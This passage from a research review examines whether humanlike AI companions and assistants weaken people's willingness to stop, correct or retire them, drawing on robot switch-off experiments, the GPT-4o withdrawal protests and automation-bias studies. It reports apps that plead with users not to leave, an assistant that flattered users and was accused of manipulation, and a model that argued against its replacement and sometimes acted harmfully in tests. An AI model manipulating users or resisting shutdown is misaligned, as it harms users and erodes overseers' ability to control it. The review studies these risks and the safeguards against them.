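The hint kept people longest, yet those who read it were no more likely than those who read a neutral reply to say that they would stop using the app, criticise it to others or want the company sued. All of these ratings rose when the app grabbed the user's arm or pleaded with them. People did rate the hint as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but apparently not by enough to make them object. A company that relies on complaints to detect manipulation could therefore miss the most effective kind.

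These experiments were conducted entirely in text, and even the arm-grabbing was an action Jessie described between asterisks. A face that looked hurt might keep people in the conversation longer, or it might make the manipulation easier to spot.

### When a company takes a companion away

Attachment is easier to see when people lose an assistant they have used for months. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarises research on two earlier cases. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, some users compared the change to the death of their companion. When another app, Soulmate, shut down, some users grieved and others tried to continue the relationship by "reincarnating" their companion on a different service.

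The largest case involved GPT-4o, a general-purpose assistant. It had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it for most users. After protests, OpenAI restored it within days for paying customers. ITPro's *OpenAI admits losing access to GPT-4o will feel frustrating for users* reports that chief executive Sam Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal.

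On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said it had brought the model back because some users needed time to move their creative work and preferred its warmth. It argued that newer models now offered that warmth and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That could still be many people, at 100,000 for every 100 million users.

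Campaigners disputed the figure, arguing that ChatGPT kept switching people to GPT-5 and that free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement accused OpenAI of breaking its promise about notice. About 30 people held a vigil outside the company's headquarters on 28 February, and by October a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures. OpenAI did not reverse its decision a second time.

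### What did the protesters want?

Two studies of posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o found that affection was only one of several motives. Lai analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts, written between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, with 6% doing both. One user called the switch to a new model "like meeting a new person".

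Losing the choice itself seems to have angered people. Posts that mentioned this loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as other posts to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to express grief or attachment. This is a correlation between kinds of wording, so it can't show that a gentler withdrawal would have prevented the protest.

In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. In 46% of the posts that made a specific demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o. In about a fifth, they objected to changes in how the model behaved, such as OpenAI's practice of moving emotional conversations to a different model. They asked for compensation or a similar remedy in only 1%.

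Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent. A post could give two reasons. These percentages are provisional because GPT-4o mini did the main coding and Wu has not finished checking its reliability. They also count posts rather than people, and the average account wrote about ten posts. Neither study can show how most users felt, since indifferent users had little reason to use the hashtag.

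### How did it end, and did later withdrawals go differently?

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it available through its API, which lets developers use models in their own software. Wu reports that four days later OpenAI also removed the API version that matched the one in ChatGPT, leaving older versions. OpenAI has scheduled the last two main text versions of GPT-4o to shut down on 14 January 2027.

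Some ChatGPT users tried to build their own versions of GPT-4o before it was withdrawn (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Like the Soulmate users' "reincarnations", these attempts show that withdrawing an assistant can move people to versions that the original company doesn't monitor.

OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than four weeks after GPT-4o, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. For the API, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5 but only three for the remaining GPT-4o versions. A user on OpenAI's developer forum complained about this.

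By contrast, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, kept Claude Opus 3 available to all paying users of its app after formally retiring it on 5 January 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It has not promised to do this for other models, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it keeps running. It did promise, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so keeping them means Anthropic could bring a retired model back.

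### Does a voice or face add to the attachment?

GPT-4o could talk as well as write. At its launch in May 2024, it laughed at jokes and let people interrupt, and Altman posted the word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI's voice. This doesn't establish that the voice explains the later protests.

The protests suggest that words mattered at least as much as the voice. When OpenAI changed the model in August 2025, it kept ChatGPT's name and the rest of the service, yet people said they had lost a friend. 量子位 describes fans who loved GPT-4o's relaxed manner, the way it picked up on what they had left unsaid, and its emoji, which are part of text. But the posts do not systematically record who typed and who talked, so the two studies can't show whether people who used the voice became more attached.

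The four-week trial by Fang and colleagues is better suited to this question because it randomly assigned people to text or voice. Emotional dependence did not differ significantly between the two groups. But the trial did not take the chatbot away at the end, and someone who scores low on a dependence questionnaire might still object to losing a familiar voice.

Voice and vision may matter to some people. In November 2026, a user of OpenAI's forum asked the company not to retire two models that read text aloud, arguing that "familiar voices matter". One GPT-4o campaigner praised how the model followed gestures and jokes during a live video session. Neither case shows how common such feelings are, and a business might want to keep a familiar voice without being fond of it.

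A better test would give people the same model for several weeks as text, a voice or an animated face, and then replace only the model or only its voice or face. If people objected as strongly to a new voice as to a new model, form would matter in its own right. Without this comparison, a difference in attachment could simply reflect people spending more time with the version they enjoyed. Researchers could also ask people to delete the assistant and record how many refused or delayed, as in the robot switch-off experiments.

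### Is this a failure of oversight or a reasonable preference?

In VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, one critic, Terre, argued that GPT-4o was so good at catering to people's preferences that it had led them to resist its retirement. On this view, the protest was evidence that the model was unsafe.

Some evidence supports this worry. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update that had made GPT-4o flatter people and endorse even dangerous decisions. Later that year, several lawsuits alleged that the model had manipulated users' emotions during long conversations. Wu notes that OpenAI also listed less "emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. People who felt helped by GPT-4o's warmth may have struggled to see that it could also harm them or others.

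But protest alone can't show manipulation, because people also protest when a company discontinues a good product. In *Please don’t retire GPT-5.1 Thinking*, a paying ChatGPT user described repeatedly giving GPT-5.1 and its successor the same prompts to compare how well they followed instructions. "I don't care if a model flatters me," the user wrote. The comparison may have been biased, since the user knew which model was which, but it's reasonable to want to keep a tool that seems to work better.

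In its announcement, OpenAI also cited low use and better replacements as reasons for retiring GPT-4o. It did not tell users the model was too dangerous to keep. Someone who wanted it for writing poetry was therefore disagreeing with a business decision, and had no duty to help end the service.

A supervisor, such as a hospital manager, who learns that an assistant is giving patients dangerous advice has to stop it, however pleasant it is to use. Attachment could make the manager reluctant to act, either because the manager is fond of the assistant or because the manager expects a backlash from people who are. GPT-4o shows how a backlash can affect a company's decision. After users protested its removal in August 2025, OpenAI restored it within days and kept it in ChatGPT for another six months. Restoring it would have been a failure of oversight if the company had discovered a serious danger.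 The final withdrawal shows that protest does not always prevent a company from acting, at least when few customers still use the model.

The user of a companion app may be the only person who can see that something is going wrong. Someone whose AI partner encourages them to stop taking their medication has to oversee the app themselves, possibly while it pleads with them to stay. The goodbye experiments suggest that most people can still leave, but the participants were adults who had known Jessie for at most 15 minutes.

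People also oppose retiring models for reasons other than attachment. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Fiora Starlight (2026) argues that many models, especially older Claude models, are averse to their own retirement and that ignoring this disrespects them. Anthropic reports that in tests with fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence and sometimes behaved harmfully when it had no other way to avoid replacement. A model that did this while talking to devoted users might be harder to stop, although the GPT-4o campaign does not show that GPT-4o was trying to save itself.

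Some of the campaign's later demands would affect oversight more than its original demand. In July 2026, an alliance led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights so that anyone could run the model. If OpenAI published them and later found a serious fault, it could not recall the copies. The alliance's fallback request, a promise not to delete the weights, would avoid this risk as long as OpenAI kept the weights secure. The promise might also make people more willing to accept a shutdown, as reassurance did for the students who hesitated over the Nao robot.

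## Which robot findings carry over to multimodal assistants, and which do not?

Findings about what a robot says, such as a plea or confident wrong advice, are the most likely to carry over to assistants, while those that depend on the robot's physical presence are the least likely. The findings that do carry over apply mostly to ordinary users, because people who oversee AI systems at work or in a laboratory seldom see a face.

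The argument that robot findings carry over to multimodal assistants depends on four conditions. People must respond socially to humanlike cues, and assistants must have the cues that produce this response. The response must change what people do, not only what they say, and it must affect the people who have the power to stop or correct the system.

### Do people respond socially to assistants?

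The main reason to doubt that robot findings carry over to multimodal assistants is that Heyselaar failed to replicate the politeness experiment. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* replies that chatbots built on language models are still new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer.

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. In the first of its two experiments, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o by text for about four minutes. Almost 68% rated it as somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% placed it towards the "conscious" end of a scale.

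When the researchers asked people to say in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% whether it understood their perspective, and 23% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, so the 75% figure probably depends a lot on the question. People react to a chatbot's manner as they would to a person's, but few seem to think much about whether it has feelings while talking to it.

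### Do assistants have the cues that matter?

Text assistants already have the conversational cues that people mention most. Voice assistants add the sound and timing of speech. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that some can now also remember things across sessions and operate other software. Companies are also giving assistants faces. xAI added animated 3D characters to its Grok app in July 2025, and Razer announced a 5.5-inch desktop hologram in January 2026 (Hamada and Gu).

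In the robot experiments, the cue that changed people's behaviour most was a plea or protest scripted by the researchers. Giving an assistant a face does not make it plead. Some companion apps do plead with users who say goodbye, so the robot findings apply to them fairly directly. An assistant that lets users leave lacks this cue unless its designers add it or training produces it by accident.

### Does the response change what people do?

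The argument is weakest where it claims that a more humanlike assistant gains more trust. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' second experiment had 2,400 participants. Some used a chatbot with a human name, a human emoji, a warm and informal style and varying reply times, while others used a neutral chatbot with a robot emoji. People rated the humanlike version about 0.4 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale and wrote more to it. They did not entrust it with more points in a trust game with real rewards or rate it as more competent or intelligent.

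The sample was large enough to rule out an effect on trust larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which makes this null result much more convincing than those from small robot studies. The study is limited because the chatbot had no voice or face, people talked about everyday subjects such as food, and a trust game does not test whether people believe an assistant's answers.

*Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) also reports that people trusted a more humanlike partner more in an emotion-recognition task, but that its human-likeness had no significant effect on how much they relied on it. Longer waits for an answer reduced both trust and reliance.

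A humanlike body may have opposite effects on different requests. In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) showed 46 people videos of a semi-humanoid robot and a small box on wheels. In a fire, 93% said they would follow the semi-humanoid and 79% said they would follow the box. But only 25% would hand their ID to the semi-humanoid, compared with 38% for the box, and 66% would unplug another robot's cable at the semi-humanoid's request, compared with 88% for the box. The sample was small, drawn from a university, and answering about imaginary situations, but the results suggest that human-likeness may not have a single effect that could carry over from robots to assistants.

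The plea in Horstmann's experiment is still the clearest case of a cue changing what people did, and that cue was verbal rather than facial.

### Do the people affected have the power to intervene?

End users can control their own use of an assistant but can't withdraw it for everyone else. Companies design assistants' faces and voices for these users, who resemble the participants in robot experiments more than other overseers do.

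Workplace reviewers check an AI's output or approve its actions on behalf of an employer. A nurse supervising a hospital avatar would see its face, but a programmer approving an agent's commands sees text. Staff at AI laboratories test models, monitor them and decide whether to release or withdraw them. They mostly read logs and dashboards, so they may never see a model's face. The face could still influence them through users who protest when a company withdraws the model.

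People can fail to review an AI's actions carefully even when it has no face to distract them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or concerning practices did this more often than those who did not, perhaps because heavy users hear about more incidents and get more approval requests. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) admitted approving requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something".

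*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding tool's permission requests. It also reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands and did worse as sessions went on. The AI agents that acted outside their limits in the serious incidents of 2026 also had no faces. For workplace reviewers and laboratory staff, repetition and time pressure look like bigger problems than embodiment.

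### No shared room, and an off switch that ends only a session

In some robot experiments, social pressure was weaker when the robot was not physically present. It should also be weaker for someone who wants to refuse an assistant on a phone. This fits research on "social mindfulness", which means making small choices that leave other people their options. *One size fits all?* reports that people showed more of it towards another person who was physically present than towards a hypothetical one. A robot that runs a language model in someone's kitchen would bring the pressure back because it is physically present.

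Switching off an assistant is also less drastic than permanently erasing a robot's memory, as Bartneck's participants had to. Someone who closes a voice app at night expects to find the same assistant in the morning, so they have less reason to hesitate. People who mourn machines tend to do so after a permanent loss. Hamada and Gu describe a Japanese temple whose head priest spent more than ten years holding memorial services for nearly 900 AIBO robot dogs that could no longer be repaired. Deleting a companion or withdrawing a model is therefore closer to the robot experiments than ending a chat is.

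### Months of use instead of ten minutes

Most robot research observes people meeting the robot for the first time. *Past, Present, and Future* (2024), a review of a decade of work on robots for wellbeing, found that 72% of studies used a single session. *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction* (2023) found that 57% of studies with children did. Many participants have little or no experience with robots, as *Lessons Learned About Designing and Conducting Studies From HRI Experts* notes, and this often makes them respond more positively.

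Excitement about a new robot or chatbot usually fades. Heyselaar cites studies in which children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage had shrunk after three weeks. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people had seven short chats with a chatbot over three weeks. Over time, they found it less socially attractive and told it less about themselves.

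People can grow more attached to a chatbot while their excitement about it fades. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of a chatbot whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They set the warmth by adjusting the model's internal activity. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

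In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warm ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, so it may reflect the approaching end more than a steadily deepening bond.

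At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were twice those of a separate group who had talked to it only once. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups, but the difference is consistent with the rise in sadness.

The evidence over longer periods is more limited. Zhao and McEwen (2025), in *The robot that stayed*, revisited 19 families four years after they had hosted a robot that helped young children read. The children had outgrown its lessons, but 18 families still had the robot, and many still charged it or used it for something else. Affection was one reason, but families may also have kept it because it was useful, for example for playing music. Keeping an old robot is also not direct evidence that people would refuse to stop a faulty one.

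Researchers have not established how long novelty lasts. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots*, a five-week study with ten sessions, could not rule out that its participants were still in the "honeymoon period". *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revised version of the media equation, which predicts that experienced users will develop habits specific to machines instead of treating them like people.

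Months of use therefore have opposing effects. A plea should startle people less after they have heard it many times, which would shorten the pauses seen in the switch-off experiments, but losing the assistant permanently should become harder. People may also check a system less as they get used to it. New users of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But Wu and colleagues cite usage records in which experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them may have replaced manual approval with interruption.

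### Memory and real competence

Robots in one-off experiments have no information about the participant, whereas an assistant may remember a user's illness, job and children. In Kirk's trial, such memory had mostly no effect on attachment. People noticed when the chatbot could draw on their earlier conversations, rating its memory at 84 out of 100, and at 33 when it could not. Yet memory did not make the chatbot more engaging or likeable, and it moved people's view of it only 3 points from "tool" towards "friend", compared with 14 points for a warm manner.

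One possible reason is that a warm chatbot seems to know its user anyway. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, the warm versions seemed 13 points more personalised. But the trial lasted only a month, and years of shared history could matter more.

The drone and evacuation experiments may understate how easily people miss a rare error from an assistant they have come to trust. A hidden operator can make a robot fail on cue, but a good assistant may be right for weeks before it makes a serious mistake. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

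A voice agent may also start preparing an action while the speaker is still correcting the request, as Xu and colleagues point out. Even a user who is willing to say "stop" may then say it too late. The switch-off experiments could not reveal this problem because their robots just waited.

### Trained supervisors instead of students

Experts seem less likely than novices to follow a machine's wrong advice on tasks they know. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a 2005 study in which less experienced physicians were more likely to change a diagnosis when it differed from a decision aid's. Among the studies covered in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), all four that found no automation bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. Three others with experts and realistic tasks found only weak evidence of it. Several studies that did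 find automation bias used online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend.

This comparison mixes expertise with motivation, since people paid per task have a reason to hurry. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares more closely matched groups, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

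Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the trials analysed, compared with 9.0% for the public, but the advice was right in many of those trials. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and sex. Both groups rejected right advice about equally often, so the cadets were not simply more stubborn.

Training is only one possible explanation. Cadets got 77% of the practice questions right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers. People who can do a task need less advice. The researchers adjusted for this difference in skill, but five practice questions measure it only roughly. The public also took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar.

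None of these advisers had a face, so the results show that expertise may protect people from bad advice, but they don't test whether it protects them from the influence of a lifelike appearance. Haring's coaching experiments come closer to testing this, and they provide no evidence that military training changes the effect of a robot's appearance.

### Real stakes

Unlike most participants in the robot experiments, someone whose assistant is about to send the wrong payment has something to lose. The assistant's pleas and politeness should therefore influence that person less, provided the person notices the problem.

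High stakes can also make people more compliant. In Weerawardhana and colleagues' imaginary fire, people often said they would follow the robot because they didn't know where else to go. Others invented an official role for it, and one thought of the robots in *Star Wars*. The researchers conclude that compliance in an emergency does not necessarily show trust. Someone frightened by chest pain at 3 a.m. might also follow an assistant's advice because they don't know where else to turn, whatever the assistant looks like. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise says that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

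### Which findings are likely to transfer?

Some weaknesses of the robot literature have nothing to do with how robots differ from assistants. Many experiments had only 10 to 40 people per group, and few laboratories have repeated each other's work. A few robot models also dominate the research. Nao alone appears in 34.5% of the child-robot studies in the 2023 review, so some findings about "robots" may apply only to small, toy-like humanoids with childish voices.

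The effects of humanlike features may also vary by culture. In Schimmelpfennig's second experiment, some of these features raised self-reported trust among Brazilian participants and lowered it among Japanese participants. Each version was tested on about 100 people per country, so these differences are provisional, but they are a reason not to assume that a result from one country holds everywhere.

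The ratings below are judgements based on this evidence. They concern end users unless the row names someone else.

| Finding from robots or other machines | Transfer to assistants | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People follow confident wrong advice | Likely | It happens with faceless systems, and an assistant that is usually right may make it worse |
| A plea or protest makes some people give way | Likely where an assistant pleads | Words carry the effect, and typed pleas already prolong conversations |
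| Human-likeness changes ratings more than reliance | Likely for text, uncertain for realistic faces | A large chatbot experiment found the same pattern, but without a voice or face |
| People become attached to a machine and mind losing it | Likely for regular users | Attachment grew during a month of typed conversations |
| People keep a sociable machine's failings secret | Uncertain | A chatbot can build rapport, but the evidence is one study with a robot in the room |
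| People obey a machine that insists they continue | Uncertain | The robots borrowed authority from researchers, and an assistant at home usually has no such backing |
| A humanlike body adds little to obedience | Uncertain | The robots tested were far less realistic than the best avatars |
| People pause for several seconds before switching a machine off | Unlikely after the first few uses | Surprise fades, and closing an app is routine and reversible |
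| Physical presence makes odd requests harder to refuse | Unlikely on a screen | There is no shared room, though household robots would restore it |
| A lifelike form weakens oversight by laboratory staff and most workplace reviewers | Unlikely | They mostly work from text, logs and dashboards |

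## What design choices and rules keep people able and willing to intervene?

Making people think before they see a machine's advice can reduce over-reliance on it, though newer tests with language models have been disappointing. Banning machines from pleading not to be stopped should make them easier to stop, but researchers have barely tested other ways to make stopping them easier. The laws now in force mostly require companies to disclose that a system is an AI, which does little for people who already know it is one.

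### Thinking before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people to make them think before they accept a machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient on a quarter of the questions. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. In the three forcing designs, people had to either answer first and then have the chance to revise, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

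| | No AI | Advice straight away | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed its choice of ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions: picked the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The fall in over-reliance has a 95% interval of about 8 to 24 percentage points, based on the standard errors. The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly. People still did much worse on these questions than those who had no AI to mislead them. Over-reliance on the AI's complete answer, including the replacement ingredient, fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

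Forcing also did not improve overall accuracy. Going by the figures, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its advice straight away and 67% with forcing. They apparently rejected slightly more good advice along with the bad. Forcing may not be worth this loss for a dinner recipe, but it is for a drug interaction, where one wrong answer can do serious harm.

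People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs, people caught the AI's errors best with the ones they trusted and liked least. A company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction would tend to drop the designs that best help people catch errors.

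Buçinca and colleagues worry that cognitive forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking. Over-reliance fell from 77% to 57% among those people and from 50% to 37% among the rest, though the second drop was not statistically significant. However, the share who picked the right ingredient despite wrong advice rose by 21 points in the first group and 17 in the second, so the benefit was fairly similar.

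Making people decide before they hear the advice does not always stop them from deferring to it. Everyone in the first drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues answered before hearing the robot's opinion, yet they usually switched when it disagreed, even though switching left them no more confident. The pictures in the meal task stayed on the screen, so people could look again, but the symbols in the drone task were no longer visible. Making people decide first probably works only when they have something to check the advice against.

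An AI's answers also have to be easy to check. Five studies with a total of 731 people found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task alone. An assistant asked about a cold remedy could therefore show the relevant line of the package leaflet next to its answer, instead of a paragraph of reasoning.

### Newer tests with language models

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

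People who looked for assumptions over-relied significantly less than those who did the what-if exercise, but no group differed significantly from the control group. The abstract's claim that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore stronger than the results support. In one of the paper's adjusted analyses, people who looked for assumptions had lower odds of accurate feedback than the control group. The experiment had a reasonable chance of detecting a fall as large as the 16 points in the meal study, but could easily have missed a 10-point fall.

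Participants found the combination of the two exercises most helpful, but it did not significantly reduce their over-reliance. So people's opinion of a safeguard is a poor guide to whether it works.

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested warnings about chatbot manipulation. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes flattered them, promoted brands or implied that it had human feelings. A separate program monitored the conversations, and an animated dog alerted some participants when the program detected manipulation.

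People followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without any help and 53.7% with brief warnings at the time. When they also had to write a reply to each warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either figure. Briefing people beforehand did not significantly help. Each group had only about 30 people, but the results don't suggest that requiring more effort protects people more. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a 373-participant study of psychiatric risk judgements, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations.

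None of these experiments gave people a lifelike adviser, so they don't show whether forcing works as well against a face as against text.

### Making a machine easier to stop

The best-supported way to reduce people's reluctance to stop an AI system is to forbid the system from pleading to continue. Horstmann's switch-off experiment in effect tested this rule, because almost everyone switched the robot off when it did not plead. The experiments with manipulative farewells suggest that the rule would also help in typed conversations.

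A ban on pleas would need careful wording, because the hint of "one more thing", which kept people chatting longest, contains no plea. Some objections are also useful. For example, a robot holding a pan of hot oil should warn people before they cut its power. A workable rule might allow factual warnings about the consequences of stopping and forbid appeals to the machine's feelings or the user's curiosity.

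A stop control outside the conversation would let people leave without telling the machine, so it would have no goodbye to answer. This seems sensible, but the evidence is indirect because none of the switch-off or farewell experiments compared such a control with a spoken or typed request. A separate control is also not enough unless the machine stays silent while people reach for it. Bartneck's participants had a dial, but the robot began to beg before they turned it.

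Rehearsing a shutdown might also help, by making a plea to stay on less surprising and showing supervisors that they are allowed to ignore it. But nobody appears to have tested such a drill, and it may not work, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training does not prevent automation bias.

Designers could make shutdown look gentler, as Oberlender and Erel did with their "falling asleep" arm, though they did not test whether people would switch it off more readily. They also mention that some robot companies update owners on repairs and offer funerals for robots that can't be repaired. These services may comfort owners, but they also encourage people to think of a broken machine as a patient.

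Designers could also show supervisors logs instead of a persona. This idea follows from the finding that a machine's words and manner sway people, but it has not been tested either. Logs don't prevent inattention, as the 97% approval rate for a coding tool with no face shows. A transcript also leaves out tone, so someone would still have to listen to audio samples. Otherwise, a supervisor might miss that a voice assistant sounded hurt whenever a customer tried to hang up.

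### Telling people that it is an AI

Disclosure can correct a false belief, so it should help most when people think they are dealing with a person. Participants in the robot experiments rarely thought that. Horstmann's participants could see that Nao was a robot, yet some left it switched on. Some of Slater's participants stopped giving the virtual woman shocks early, even though they knew she was not real.

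Disclosing other facts has also failed to change behaviour. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe a shopping experiment in which an AI promoted sponsored products. Fewer than one person in four noticed the steering, and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce its effect. In another experiment, people who recognised that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted. Both experiments concerned awareness of a commercial motive rather than awareness that the adviser was an AI, so they are only indirect evidence about AI labels.

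In the AI Watchdog experiment, people flagged messages in which the chatbot claimed human qualities only 14% of the time, though that was more often than they flagged any other kind of manipulation. They followed 73.3% of the recommendations that came with such claims. Brief warnings changed people's behaviour without significantly increasing their awareness of manipulation, so recognising manipulation and resisting it seem to be partly separate.

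The timing and content of a disclosure probably matter more than whether one is given. A notice at the start of a conversation comes long before any bad advice, and people learn to ignore a warning they see repeatedly, although changing its appearance slows this down. Telling people how often the system gets the kind of question they are asking wrong might help more. In the drone task, people who thought the robot more intelligent were more likely to give way to it, even though it had told everyone that it was fallible, so a general disclaimer evidently still allowed a lot of misplaced confidence.

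### Using plainer voices and faces

The evidence suggests that a less humanlike design would do little to reduce misplaced trust on factual questions. People in the drone task deferred to a text box almost as often as to a talking humanoid, although a face that people mistake for a real one might have more influence.

It is also hard to design a machine that people don't treat socially. Oberlender and Erel describe an experiment with a robot that was a small ball rolling on a dome. Participants only had to sort its movements into forwards and backwards, but they still interpreted the movements as signs of whether the robot wanted to interact. In another study, people took an automatic door's opening as a greeting. Removing the face from a robot that leans, nods and turns towards its user may therefore do less than designers hope to stop people treating it socially.

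Removing humanlike features also has drawbacks. Designers use them because people easily understand and accept a machine that nods or looks at the thing it is about to pick up. Holbrook and colleagues cite research in which people found physical robots more engaging and pleasant, and on-screen agents more engaging when they had expressions or gestures. People who can't see a screen or read well may need a clear, natural voice to use an assistant at all, and they can't correct its answers unless they can follow them.

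Some expressive behaviour can help or harm oversight. Holbrook and colleagues mention a robot that made an obvious error and reacted with humanlike emotion. People rated it as more trustworthy than a neutral version that had made no error. The reaction helps people notice that something went wrong, but it also led them to trust the robot more than its performance justified. A plain statement of the error and how to fix it might inform people without raising their trust in this way.

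### What the law requires in late 2026

| Rule | Applies from | Covers | Disclosure | Stopping or leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems | Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias | Overseers must be able to override the system and stop it |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 | AI that deals directly with people | That it is an AI, unless this is obvious | No rule |
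| China's interim measures | 15 July 2026 | Services for ongoing emotional interaction | That it is an AI and not a real person | Easy exit, which the provider may not obstruct |
| California's SB 243 | Mostly 1 January 2026 | Companion chatbots | That it is an AI, if a reasonable person would be misled | No rule |

None of these rules limits how realistic a face or voice may be.

#### The European Union

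The European Commission's *Article 14* is the closest the law comes to a right to intervene. It says overseers must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" a system's output and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The rule covers people whose job is to supervise high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but generally not someone chatting to an assistant at home.

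These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union adopted a regulation that postponed them to December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. The regulation also changes how the Act treats machinery, which includes many robots. The Commission must write matching requirements into EU machinery law, and these must apply by August 2028.

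The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and working conditions as causes of the bias. The experiments support the second criticism. A nurse who has been taught what automation bias is could still miss errors if her hospital gives her only 20 seconds to check each recommendation.

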